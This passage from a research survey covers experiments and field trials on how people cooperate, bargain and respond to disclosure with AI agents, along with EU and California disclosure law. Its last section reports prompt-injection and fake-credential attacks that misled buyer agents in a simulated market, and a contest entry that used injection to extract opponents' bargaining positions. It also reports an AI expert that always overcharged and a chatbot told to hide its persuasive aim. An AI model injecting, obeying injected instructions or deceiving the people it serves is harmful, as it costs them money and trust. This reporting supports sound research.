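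Anwar and Georgalos found that people cooperated often with an openly labelled AI when they could chat with it. Their 234 participants, at two British universities, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and earned £14.89 on average. Participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% when they chatted once before each game, and 85% when they chatted before every round. When they chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the AI, but this difference was borderline and no longer clear in the last three games.

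This does not prove that chat removes the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos did not have humans play each other without chat, so they can't tell whether there was a penalty to remove. Participants also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI in each round but only 40 seconds with a human, to allow for the AI's delays. Because the games were repeated, participants could gain from cooperating even if they felt no obligation to the AI.

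Participants seemed to treat the two kinds of partner differently. With chat before every round, tit for tat best described 40% of those playing a human but none of those playing the AI. Unconditional cooperation best described 40% of those playing the AI and 15% of those playing a human. But the AI rarely defected first, so it is hard to know whether these participants would have kept cooperating if it had.

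Labels may also matter less when people can't see who did what. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that in groups with anonymous, combined feedback, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but partner labels did not.

### Effects on the next human partner

Treating machines badly could also affect how people treat each other. After the first ten rounds, Harrell and Traeger's participants played ten more with a new partner, who really was human. Those who had just played a supposed bot cooperated less with this person than those who had played a supposed human, with the odds of cooperation 52% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second. A 26% reduction in the odds would lower a cooperation rate of 60% to about 53%.

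Suspicion could instead explain the first result, because people who had just played a bot were more likely to suspect that their second partner was also a bot. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people at random instead of matching those with the same earlier experience. The difference in suspicion disappeared, but a smaller drop in cooperation remained. Participants also reported less empathy for bots before playing them, and this accounted for part of the drop.

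The bot's behaviour also affected how participants treated the next person. Those who had played a tit-for-tat bot were more cooperative at first, though in the second experiment this effect faded after about five rounds. Those whose bot had always defected became less cooperative as the rounds went on. A shop employee who handles difficult agents all morning might be less patient with the next human customer, but the experiments followed people for only ten rounds.

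### From small prizes to shops

The stakes in these games ranged from about $2 to the price of a meal, so the experiments don't show how people would behave with hundreds of dollars at stake. People might become more selfish towards everyone, which would shrink the gap between how they treat humans and machines, or they might find machines more tempting to exploit, which would widen it.

Shops also face consequences that the games leave out. The second player in a one-off trust game can take the 100 points and leave. A shop that took Maya's $189 and sent nothing could expect her to dispute the payment, write a bad review or sue, so it would usually have good reason to send the headphones, whatever its staff felt about her agent. Many of its decisions are also automated or set by company policy, so an employee's guilt may play no part in them.

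The machine penalty is more likely to matter for favours that nobody can enforce, such as accepting a late return or cancelling a mistaken order after the deadline. Even there, the comparison is imperfect because players in the games gave up their own money, whereas an employee who grants a refund gives up the employer's. An employee might be more generous for that reason, or might refuse because approving an unusual request from a machine is harder to justify to a manager.

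The players also had only a few fixed options and could not haggle over a price. A person who feels no guilt about exploiting a machine could still get a worse deal from one that bargains well.

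## Bargaining experiments with people and AI

If Maya's agent haggles with a shop employee and gets a bad price, the employee may be less generous towards software, or the agent may bargain worse than Maya would have. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing only what people believe about their partner or only how the partner behaves. Many experiments change both at once, which is closer to real dealings but makes the cause of a bad price harder to find.

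### Three players and 12 points

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, changed only the label. Their 2,234 participants in the United States bargained online in groups of three over how to split 12 points. All three players could agree on a split, or two could agree and leave the third with nothing. They bargained by moving around a grid in which each cell stood for one way of splitting the points, and could not send messages. A deal became final once at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds.

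Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes, so everyone gained from a quick deal. Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels. One round, picked at random, determined each player's bonus of up to £3.06.

The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. The researchers assigned the labels, and players could not see their own, so knowing their label could not affect how they played. Players with either label also came from the same pool, followed the same rules and had the same incentives. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label, including any indirect effect, such as an AI-labelled player becoming more or less demanding after a series of low offers. Only 9% of players said afterwards that they had doubted whether the supposed AI players were really AI.

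In groups that contained both labels, AI-labelled players earned about 18% less than human-labelled players.

| Groups with both labels | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

The difference began with the opening offers. In their first proposal of each round, players who faced one opponent of each kind offered about 3.3 points to the human-labelled one and about 2.5 to the AI-labelled one. An equal split would have given each player 4. Neither this gap nor the gap in earnings clearly shrank over the ten rounds, even though the players got to know each other's style. Younger players favoured human-labelled opponents more. Those under 30 offered them 0.86 points more than AI-labelled ones, while those aged 50 or over offered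 them 0.47 more.

The label mostly affected how players split the money. Averaged over all three members, players in mixed groups earned about £0.80 a round, almost the same as in groups where everyone had the human label. An AI-labelled player lost most when the other two both had the human label, with an earnings gap of £0.223 a round, compared with £0.117 in groups with two AI-labelled players.

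### Left out of the deal, or given less

AI-labelled players could earn less because others left them out of deals or because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. Godazgar and colleagues split the gap into these two parts:

- exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × £0.935 ≈ £0.044
- worse terms: (£0.996 − £0.873) × 0.859 ≈ £0.106

The first line multiplies the difference in how often players joined a deal by the average earnings of those who did. The second multiplies the difference in earnings by the average rate of joining. Worse terms therefore account for 71% of the gap, and exclusion for 29%. (The total of £0.150 is slightly below the £0.154 in the table because this calculation gives every round equal weight.)

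An earlier experiment used the same game to compare men and women, and found that women earned less mostly because others left them out of deals. Checking only whether AI-labelled players were included in deals would have missed most of their disadvantage. All three players were included in 58% of deals, and AI-labelled players still earned about £0.117 less in those. Players who joined a deal last usually got the smallest share, but AI-labelled players were not clearly more likely to join last. They got about half a point less than human-labelled players who joined at the same stage.

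Godazgar and colleagues predicted that players would keep more points for themselves in two-player deals with an AI-labelled partner, but this prediction failed. Players who could choose between one opponent of each kind kept an average of 5.37 points in deals with the AI-labelled one and 5.26 in deals with the human-labelled one, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the one-sided test that the researchers had originally planned, the difference in points would have been significant, but the difference in money would not.

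This result is consistent with the worse terms AI-labelled players got overall, because the failed prediction concerned only two-member deals and most deals had three members. A player can also reject a poor offer and try the other opponent, in which case the poor deal never appears in the data.

The experiment doesn't show why people offered AI-labelled players less. They may have felt they owed software less, which is the usual explanation of the machine penalty in cooperation games. They may also have expected software to settle for less, in which case the low offers were a bargaining tactic. A shop employee with either belief would quote Maya's agent a higher price.

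### An offer game in which delay is costly

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) used a game closer to haggling between a buyer and a seller. The first player offers the second a share of 100 points. If the second player refuses, he makes a counteroffer. If the first player refuses that, she makes a final offer, and if the second player refuses it, both get nothing. With each new stage, the first player's points fall to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%.

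If both players cared only about money, the right opening offer could be worked out from the end:

- In the last stage, the second player would accept almost nothing. The first player could keep all 100 points, which by then would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36 to her.
- In the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer her 60 points, because 0.6 × 60 = 36. He would keep 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to him.
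- In the opening stage, he should accept anything above 16 points, so she should offer him about 16 and keep 84.

Hardly anyone played this way. Fu and colleagues recruited 78 people, mostly students, at the University of Osaka. Each played ten rounds, with roles assigned at random, and earned 2,324 yen on average. One group of 26 bargained with each other. Another 26 bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not affect anyone's pay. The remaining 26 also bargained with GPT-5.4, but its points could affect another participant's pay. Each person in this group had a 50% chance of being paid their own earnings and a 50% chance of being paid what an AI in the same role had earned against somebody else.

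| Partner | Average opening offer to this partner | Share of this partner's unfair opening offers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.7 points | 85.3% |
| AI whose points go to nobody | 38.2 points | 86.0% |
| AI whose points may go to a participant | 38.3 points | 97.6% |

An offer of less than 50 points counts as unfair here. After adjusting for the round and personal characteristics, Fu and colleagues found that people offered humans about 3.8 points more than they offered the AI whose points went to nobody. People offered an even split to humans in 27 of 130 cases and to this AI in 9 of 130.

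Both the label and the partner's behaviour differed between these two groups, so the lower offers don't prove that people were prejudiced against the AI. Participants played ten rounds, so they could learn what the model would accept. It accepted about 85% of these lower offers, which gave people little reason to offer more.

The comparison between the two AI groups is easier to interpret, because the model behaved almost identically in both. It offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. The second player could not gain by refusing such an offer, because even all 100 points in the next stage would be worth only 40 to him. A refusal therefore looks like a punishment for an unfair offer. People refused 18 of 129 unfair offers when the AI's points went to nobody, but only 3 of 126 when another participant might receive them.

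The payment rule makes this result more convincing. People in the third group had only a 50% chance of receiving their own earnings, so refusing an offer cost them less on average. If they had thought only about their own money, they should have refused more often. However, they had to infer from how their own pay was calculated that the AI's points could go to someone else, and many later reported that the rule had not strongly affected their decisions.

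Evidence is mixed on whether people punish unfair software more than unfair humans. Fu and colleagues found no overall difference, and in the last five rounds people were less willing to accept unfair offers from humans than from the AI. But they cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people playing a repeated game rejected disadvantageous offers more often if the offers came from an AI.

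### When it helps that the agent acts for a person

In von Schenk and colleagues' games, people shared much more with a machine when another participant received its earnings. Godazgar and colleagues found no such benefit. They told roughly half their participants that the AI players acted independently, and the rest that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. AI-labelled players earned £0.160 a round less than human-labelled players when described as independent, and £0.148 less when participants were told about possible delegation. The £0.012 difference could easily be due to chance, although the experiment could not quite rule out a modest effect.

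These findings seem to disagree about whether Maya benefits if her agent mentions her, but they fit together better if we separate making offers from responding to them. Someone who refuses an offer takes money away from the person behind the agent, so knowing about that person is a reason not to refuse out of spite. Someone who makes an offer also has to guess how little the other side will accept. Knowing about the person behind the agent doesn't change that guess if the agent would accept the same low offer anyway.

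Fu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The first player in their game has a strong position and may use it even if she feels some concern for the beneficiary. By contrast, participants in von Schenk and colleagues' study had partners who could not refuse, so concern for the beneficiary could affect the result more.

Mentioning the principal therefore seems more likely to save a deal than to improve the opening offer. If Maya's agent offers $180 for the $189 headphones, an employee who knows about Maya may be less likely to reject the offer just because it came from software. But the shop's first quote will probably be no lower.

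Fu and colleagues' experiment is the better evidence on acceptances, but it is weak evidence on offers because it had so few participants. They estimated that a human beneficiary raised offers by 0.2 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.5. A rise of 3.5 points would nearly close the gap between humans and the AI. Godazgar and colleagues' much larger experiment is better evidence that offers stay low. Opening offers to AI-labelled opponents fell short by somewhat less when the AI was described as a delegate, but the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

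### Holding out against a pricing algorithm

People can also be the buyers, with software setting the price. A shop's algorithm that lowers its price after a refusal gives customers a reason to refuse even a good offer. Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, tested whether they do. His 1,207 American participants could spend part of $10 on a Walmart gift card worth $10. The price started at $7, and the algorithm raised it by $1 after each purchase and lowered it by $1 after each refusal. One participant in ten, chosen at random, received the outcome of one round.

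All participants knew that an algorithm set the prices, so the experiment does not compare software with a human seller. Porat varied how many rounds people played and, in some groups, what they knew about the pricing or whether they could control their data. Nobody knew how many rounds there would be until the last one began. People in their last round had no reason to think about future prices, so Porat could compare them with people who expected to continue.

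In the first round, both kinds of participants bought about equally often, perhaps because they had not yet seen the price react. In the second round, 45% of those who knew it was their last bought the card, compared with 31% and 27% in the two groups that expected more rounds. Some people evidently gave up a purchase to get a lower price later. The difference was smaller in the third round and could be due to chance.

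Porat told another group at the start that their decisions might raise or lower later prices. In the second round, this group's purchase rate was 20.5 percentage points lower than that of uninformed people in their last round. In the third, the difference was 11.1 points. He concludes that disclosure made people hold back more.

Those figures overstate the effect of disclosure, however, because uninformed people who expected more rounds also held back from buying. Compared with them, the informed group bought only about 4 percentage points less often in both the second and the third round. With groups of this size, such a small difference could be due to chance. People seem to have held back mostly because they had watched the price change, and a shop cannot hide price changes from a regular customer.

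Holding back can also hurt both customers and the shop if many customers refuse purchases that would benefit both sides. Porat separately asked everyone for the most they would pay for the card. Among participants whose price was no higher than this amount, 55% of the informed refused in the second round, compared with 24% of the uninformed in their last round. Some of those refusals may be errors, since people do not always know what a gift card is worth to them. Porat (2026), in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms*, argues on theoretical grounds that mandatory disclosure of pricing based on customers' behavior may reduce overall welfare even though it leaves consumers better informed.

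Two more groups in the experiment could stop the algorithm from using a decision, either before or after they made it. They tended to hide their purchases and let the algorithm use their refusals. Maya's agent could use the same tactics at many shops at once and would not get tired of waiting, so a shop that lowers its price after every refusal may train agents to refuse. Porat tested only people, though, and agents might hold out more or less.

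### Advice that the buyer cannot check

Haggling over a gift card is fairly safe because the buyer knows what it is. But a driver whose mechanic recommends an expensive repair may not know whether the car needed it, even afterwards. Economists call services like this credence goods. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* tested in experiments whether people trust AI experts to provide such services.

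In each market, four experts set prices and four consumers decided whether to visit one. Every consumer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. A solved problem was worth 10 to the consumer. The cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A consumer who stayed away kept 1.6. Without any rules, an expert could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

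With no rules, 66% of consumers visited an expert when the experts were human. When the experts were AI, between 44% and 50% did, depending on which examples of earlier play the AI was given. When experts had to solve whatever problem the consumer had, 77% to 78% of consumers visited one, whether the experts were human or AI.

The consumers were right to be wary of the AI experts. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model instructed to maximise the expert's earnings. In markets without rules, it always provided the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Only about 30% of human experts intended to cheat any of their four consumers. If all four consumers had stayed out of the market, they would have kept 6.4 between them. Without rules, they earned 7.4 with human experts but at most 3.6 with AI experts, and they lost money in two of the three AI versions.

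*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* therefore changed the label and the behaviour together. The AI experts also set different prices from the human ones, so the label alone may not explain why fewer people visited them. But the effect of liability suggests that fear of paying for a useless treatment was a large part of why. Liability did not stop overcharging, and in two of the three versions, consumers who visited liable AI experts still earned about a quarter less than those who visited liable human experts.

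A further experiment let human experts delegate their decisions to the model. In half of the games, they could also choose its goal, such as maximising their own earnings or the combined earnings of expert and consumer. Without rules, revealing the chosen goals raised the share of consumers who visited an expert from 66% to 80%. It also raised total earnings from 52% to 74% of the maximum, as consumers moved away from models that served only the expert. When every model served only the expert, revealing this lowered the share of consumers who visited from 70% to 56%.

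Consumers thus responded to information about the AI's goal, beyond the fact that it was an AI. In the experiment, they could rely on that information because the researchers guaranteed it. A real repair firm could claim that its agent acts in the customer's interest while telling it to maximise profit, unless somebody can check the agent's instructions.

### Bargaining styles without a label

Other experiments leave out the label and compare how people and software bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. For example, if blue chips are worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, both gain when the second buys them for $0.50 each.

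The researchers recruited 216 people and ran the same games with groups of AI models and groups of purpose-built statistical agents. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain, and the best AI model, GPT-4o, achieved about 62%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the AI models often offered more than they requested, and the other models usually accepted.

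Each statistical agent estimated the other players' values from the trades those players accepted and refused, then proposed whichever trade would bring it the most on average. These agents asked for more than they gave, and other players often refused, but the agents still achieved the largest gains, up to 80% of the maximum.

Because people, models and statistical agents never played each other, these results don't show how each would do against the others. An agent that gives away too much could do well among equally generous agents and badly against a tough human seller. The AI models also date from 2024, and newer ones may concede less. Fu and colleagues describe a more direct test by Chen and Huang (2026), in which human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. In most conditions, the outcomes resembled those between humans. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the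 two sides could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers got higher prices.

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a similar chip-trading game in groups of three. In one game, an AI adviser suggested each move. In another, an AI coach commented on the player's own idea. In a third, players could have an AI delegate move for them. Everyone in a group had access to the same kind of help, but each player chose turn by turn whether to use it, and the other players weren't shown that choice.

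Fewer participants preferred the delegate (19%) than the adviser (44%), yet only access to the delegate clearly increased the group's total gains. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in all three games, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals.

Players who did not use the delegate also earned 21.6% more when others used it, because the AI proposed trades that were good for both sides. Such trades were possible because the chips were worth different amounts to different players. In Godazgar and colleagues' game, by contrast, everyone valued the points equally, so one player's larger share had to come from someone else. A capable buyer's agent might also find a deal that benefits the shop. If Maya is in no hurry, for example, it might find a cheaper model that takes longer to deliver and that the shop has too many of in its warehouse.

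Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that people can gain from an AI's offers when they don't know an AI made them. They might have refused some of those offers if they had known, but the experiment did not compare hidden AI help with openly labelled help.

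## Field trials of telling customers they face an AI

Unlike the players in laboratory games, where researchers attach the AI label, a firm's customers have not agreed to take part in a study, and they can hang up or go elsewhere. Few field trials isolate the effect of disclosure by telling a random subset of customers that they face an AI. Most compare an AI with human staff, who may also differ from it in skill.

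### A loan offer by phone

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known trial that randomised disclosure. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received a tightly scripted sales call offering to renew a loan, from either an employee or a chatbot. Some of the chatbots said they were chatbots before the conversation, some said so later, and some never did.

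When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, chatbots sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%. If an undisclosed chatbot sold 100 loans, a disclosed one would sell about 20 over the same number of calls, and an inexperienced employee about 25.

Customers who heard the announcement were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same software. According to *Machines vs. Humans*, sales fell less when the disclosure came late or when the customer had used AI before. But late disclosure is hard to defend as transparency, because it withholds the information while the customer is deciding. The finding about experience suggests that the fall in sales could be smaller today, now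 that far more people use AI.

### Truck drivers and filler words

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, also randomised disclosure, in calls that date from 2022 or earlier. A voice chatbot at YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, called 11,000 drivers to ask whether they could take a load. With some drivers it first introduced itself as AI customer service. Some versions also used interjections and filler words, such as "um", to sound more human. The online appendix by Xu and colleagues compares each version with a chatbot that spoke plainly and disclosed nothing:

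| Version of the chatbot | Drivers who responded | Drivers inclined to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech, disclosed | −11.1 points | +0.8 points (could be chance) |
| Human-like speech, not disclosed | +7.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Human-like speech, disclosed | +1.8 points (could be chance) | +15.0 points |

Xu and colleagues conclude that human-like speech may counteract the effect of disclosure. It did make up for the lost responses, but even among chatbots with human-like speech, disclosure lowered drivers' response rate by about 5.5 points.

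Disclosure had no clear effect on how many drivers were inclined to take the load. The effect of disclosure in plain speech could be anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4. Perhaps most of the drivers who stopped responding had no use for the load anyway. The disclosure was also rather muddled, because the chatbot then called itself "the dispatcher", as the undisclosed version did.

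The drivers had less reason to be wary than the borrowers because they stood to earn money and would negotiate the price with a person later. The borrowers had to decide about a loan while talking to the chatbot. Disclosure may therefore hurt a firm more when the AI asks for a commitment, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to prove this.

### Trials that compared AI with human staff

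*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a large and lasting disadvantage for AI in debt collection. A Chinese lender randomly assigned some overdue loans to human callers from the start, and others to an AI until the fifth day and humans after that. By the fifth day, the AI had collected less than the human callers, with a gap of about 12% of the overdue amount. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but it was still about 1% of the overdue amount a year later. Borrowers the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

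Choi and colleagues did not randomise disclosure, which was hardly needed because the AI's synthetic voice was easy to recognise. In the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with human callers, and those who promised the AI broke their promises more often. This resembles the laboratory finding that people feel less obliged to machines. But the AI could only sort what borrowers said into seven categories and reply from a script, so its lack of skill may explain much of the gap.

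*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports nearly the opposite from two trials in which AI debt collectors did not disclose that they were AI. They collected 49% to 94% more than human staff when their tone suited the borrower, for example when they were friendly to people only slightly late. With an unsuitable tone, they did worse than the humans. Secrecy may not explain their success, because these trials didn't randomise disclosure either and the software was different.

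Job applicants accepted an interviewer quite readily when it told them it was an AI. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomised whether a person or an AI held the interview, but the AI always disclosed what it was at the start. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.7% received a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human. In a third group that could choose, 78% picked the AI.

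Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. This is the trial's closest measure of the drawbacks of telling applicants they were talking to an AI, and it leaves out anyone who disliked the AI but continued because they needed the job. Applicants also knew that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

The largest recent sales trial also can't show the effect of telling customers they face an AI, because both of its AI sales agents opened with the words "I'm an AI shopping assistant". *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) randomly assigned most of its 14.8 million visitors, across 100 websites, to one of the two AI agents and the rest to human chat staff or no agent. On the 20 sites with human chat staff, 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with Tannenbaum's agent, Javo, went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared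 with 11.20% for human staff.

Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that operates Javo, so he has a commercial interest in this result. The percentages also leave out visitors who read the greeting and closed the window without writing a message, whereas Luo and colleagues checked that hang-ups did not explain their result. Still, the trial is evidence that an AI can say it is an AI and sell about as well as people do, at least to customers who choose to start a chat.

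In other online chats, an AI helps a human employee answer the customer. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Alibaba that randomly gave some customer service staff an AI that suggested replies. Customers rated the service more highly but came back with the same problem about as often. The trial does not test disclosure, because customers were still dealing with a person.

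### Stating the aim as well as the identity

Customers who know they are talking to an AI still know little about whether to trust its advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether also revealing the AI's aim helps. In their online experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and the third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included hiding its goal.

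The chat moved people's opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the label. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of the label. Revealing the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who read them also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

The label probably failed because customers already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. The experiment doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues, because customers who hear a voice on the phone that passes for human do learn something new from the announcement.

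Shoppers reacted much less to a warning about sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), 2,012 people each chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants tried to name the sponsored books. The last column shows the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who had noticed nothing scored zero.

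| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By the same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

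The warning and labels lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but this could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about 12 points. People choosing at random would pick sponsored books 20% of the time. Relative to that baseline, the warning and labels removed about a seventh of the chatbot's influence, while revealing the instructions in the policy experiment removed about half.

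One possible explanation is that shoppers who liked a sponsored book's description had no strong reason to refuse it, since the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average than the others. The two notices also differed. Salvi and colleagues told people which books the chatbot would promote, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people how the chatbot would try to persuade them and that it would conceal this. The second notice combined several facts, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

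### Bias or sensible caution

Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to customers' prejudice against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. However, they measured competence by purchases, which are a success for the lender but not necessarily for the borrower. A borrower who hung up may have avoided a loan she didn't need. But Choi and colleagues describe the offer as attractive, and if they are right, many of the customers who hung up gave up a worthwhile loan.

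Caution towards a seller's tool does not easily explain why customers bought so much less from the disclosed chatbot than from proficient employees, who worked for the same lender and sold the same loan. A customer has good reason to be warier of software than of an employee only if the software is better at steering her or harder to hold to account. Salvi and colleagues' results give today's shoppers some grounds for this extra wariness, because few participants noticed the steering. However, that experiment compared chatbots with a search page, not with salespeople, and the chatbots of 2019 sold no more than proficient staff.

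Customers may also hang up on a machine because they reasonably guess that its offer is a poor one. Automated calls cost almost nothing, so a firm can use them for offers that would not be worth an employee's time. The guess was wrong in the 2019 trial, where employees and chatbots made the same offer, but the customers couldn't know that.

The newer evidence suggests that people care about what the AI is meant to get from them, rather than disliking machines in general. Most job applicants chose the AI, and people in the policy experiment felt colder towards the chatbot when they learned its instructions, but not when it was labelled as an AI. Prejudice probably explains part of the gap between chatbots and employees in 2019, but a firm shouldn't assume that customers are wrong whenever disclosure loses it a sale. If it responds by making the AI sound more human, it may win back some customers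 who had good reason to be careful.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. People must be told no later than the first interaction, which rules out the late disclosure that softened the fall in loan sales. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content has applied to older systems since 2 December, according to the European Commission.

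The duty also covers an agent that acts for a consumer. Guidelines by the European Commission (2026) list AI agents among the systems concerned and hold the provider responsible regardless of who uses the system. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but not the provider. If Maya's agent phones a shop in Paris, Maya has no duty under this rule to tell the employee that the caller is an AI, but the company that supplies the agent must have built it to do so. None of these field trials tested how employees respond to such a call.

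An agent often can't tell whether a person will read its message. According to the legal news site Conventus Law, draft guidelines from May 2026 would have required an agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person was reasonably foreseeable. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists direct interaction with a natural person among the conditions for the duty, so it does not cover purely automated dealings.

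California's bot law is older and narrower. As enacted in 2018, and in force from July 2019, it forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and encourage a purchase or sale. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law applies to anyone who uses a bot, so it could cover a buyer whose agent poses as a human to deceive a seller. But an agent that merely fails to mention that it is software does not necessarily break the law, and the law does not cover phone calls.

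Neither law generally requires an agent to state its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor and explain how it uses any personal data to target people. They want agents' statements of purpose to be binding and open to audit. Both laws also protect only people, so when Maya's agent bargains with the shop's agent and no employee is involved, neither law requires the agents to identify themselves to each other.

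## Test markets where agents are manipulated or outbargained

When Maya's agent haggles with the shop's agent, Maya can lose money in two ways. The shop's agent may bargain better, such as by asking for a lot and conceding slowly, or it may manipulate her agent with a false claim about the headphones or a planted instruction. Either could cost her $20. A seller who holds out for a good price has done nothing wrong, but Maya can check a false claim and may have grounds for a legal complaint about it.

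Most of the evidence comes from test markets where AI agents trade imaginary goods, because researchers can introduce false claims there without harming real customers. Anthropic has also run two small experiments in its offices with real goods.

### False credentials and planted instructions

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which customers' AI agents order from the AI agents of restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, questions their agents, receives offers and pays for one. A complete order is worth twice the average price of its items to the customer, and an order missing any requested item or extra is worth nothing.

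When the search returned the three best matches and every business was honest, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave customers nearly the greatest possible gain. Bansal and colleagues then gave some businesses manipulative descriptions with fake awards and certificates, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injections of two strengths.

| Model behind the customers' agents | Effect of false credentials and other persuasion | Effect of prompt injection |
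|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | Some, from the stronger version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest business | Often every payment went to the dishonest business |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after fake credentials or reviews | Often every payment went to the dishonest business |

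The model therefore mattered a great deal. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B are small models that people can run on their own hardware, so the agents most likely to lack a credential from a large platform may also be among the easiest to trick. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may resist manipulation better.

Agents that resisted manipulation were not necessarily good at comparing offers. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some conditions. The customer loses nothing by this when the offers are equal, but a shop that knows about the habit could exploit it without lying, by replying instantly with a high price.

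Customers also did worse when their agents were shown more businesses. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra results led some of them to contact worse ones.

### Prompt injection in a negotiation contest

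In the Microsoft market, dishonest businesses used prompt injection to win orders. A negotiator can also use it to find out what the other side would accept. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations in total, over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

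The entry that captured the most value for itself used a prompt injection to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed any opponent that offered less than that opponent had revealed it could offer. The entry's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. Because the entry combined the injection with an ordinary pressure tactic, it is unclear from the contest how much of its success came from the injection.

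This entry did not win overall, because the ranking also counted the other side's satisfaction, and opposing agents rated it in the bottom 4%. A shop that sells Maya one pair of headphones may not care how her agent rates the conversation, so manipulation might hurt the shop less than it hurt this entry. The agent with the best combined results prepared thoroughly before each negotiation, and its instructions included safeguards against opponents seeing its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value captured and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction.

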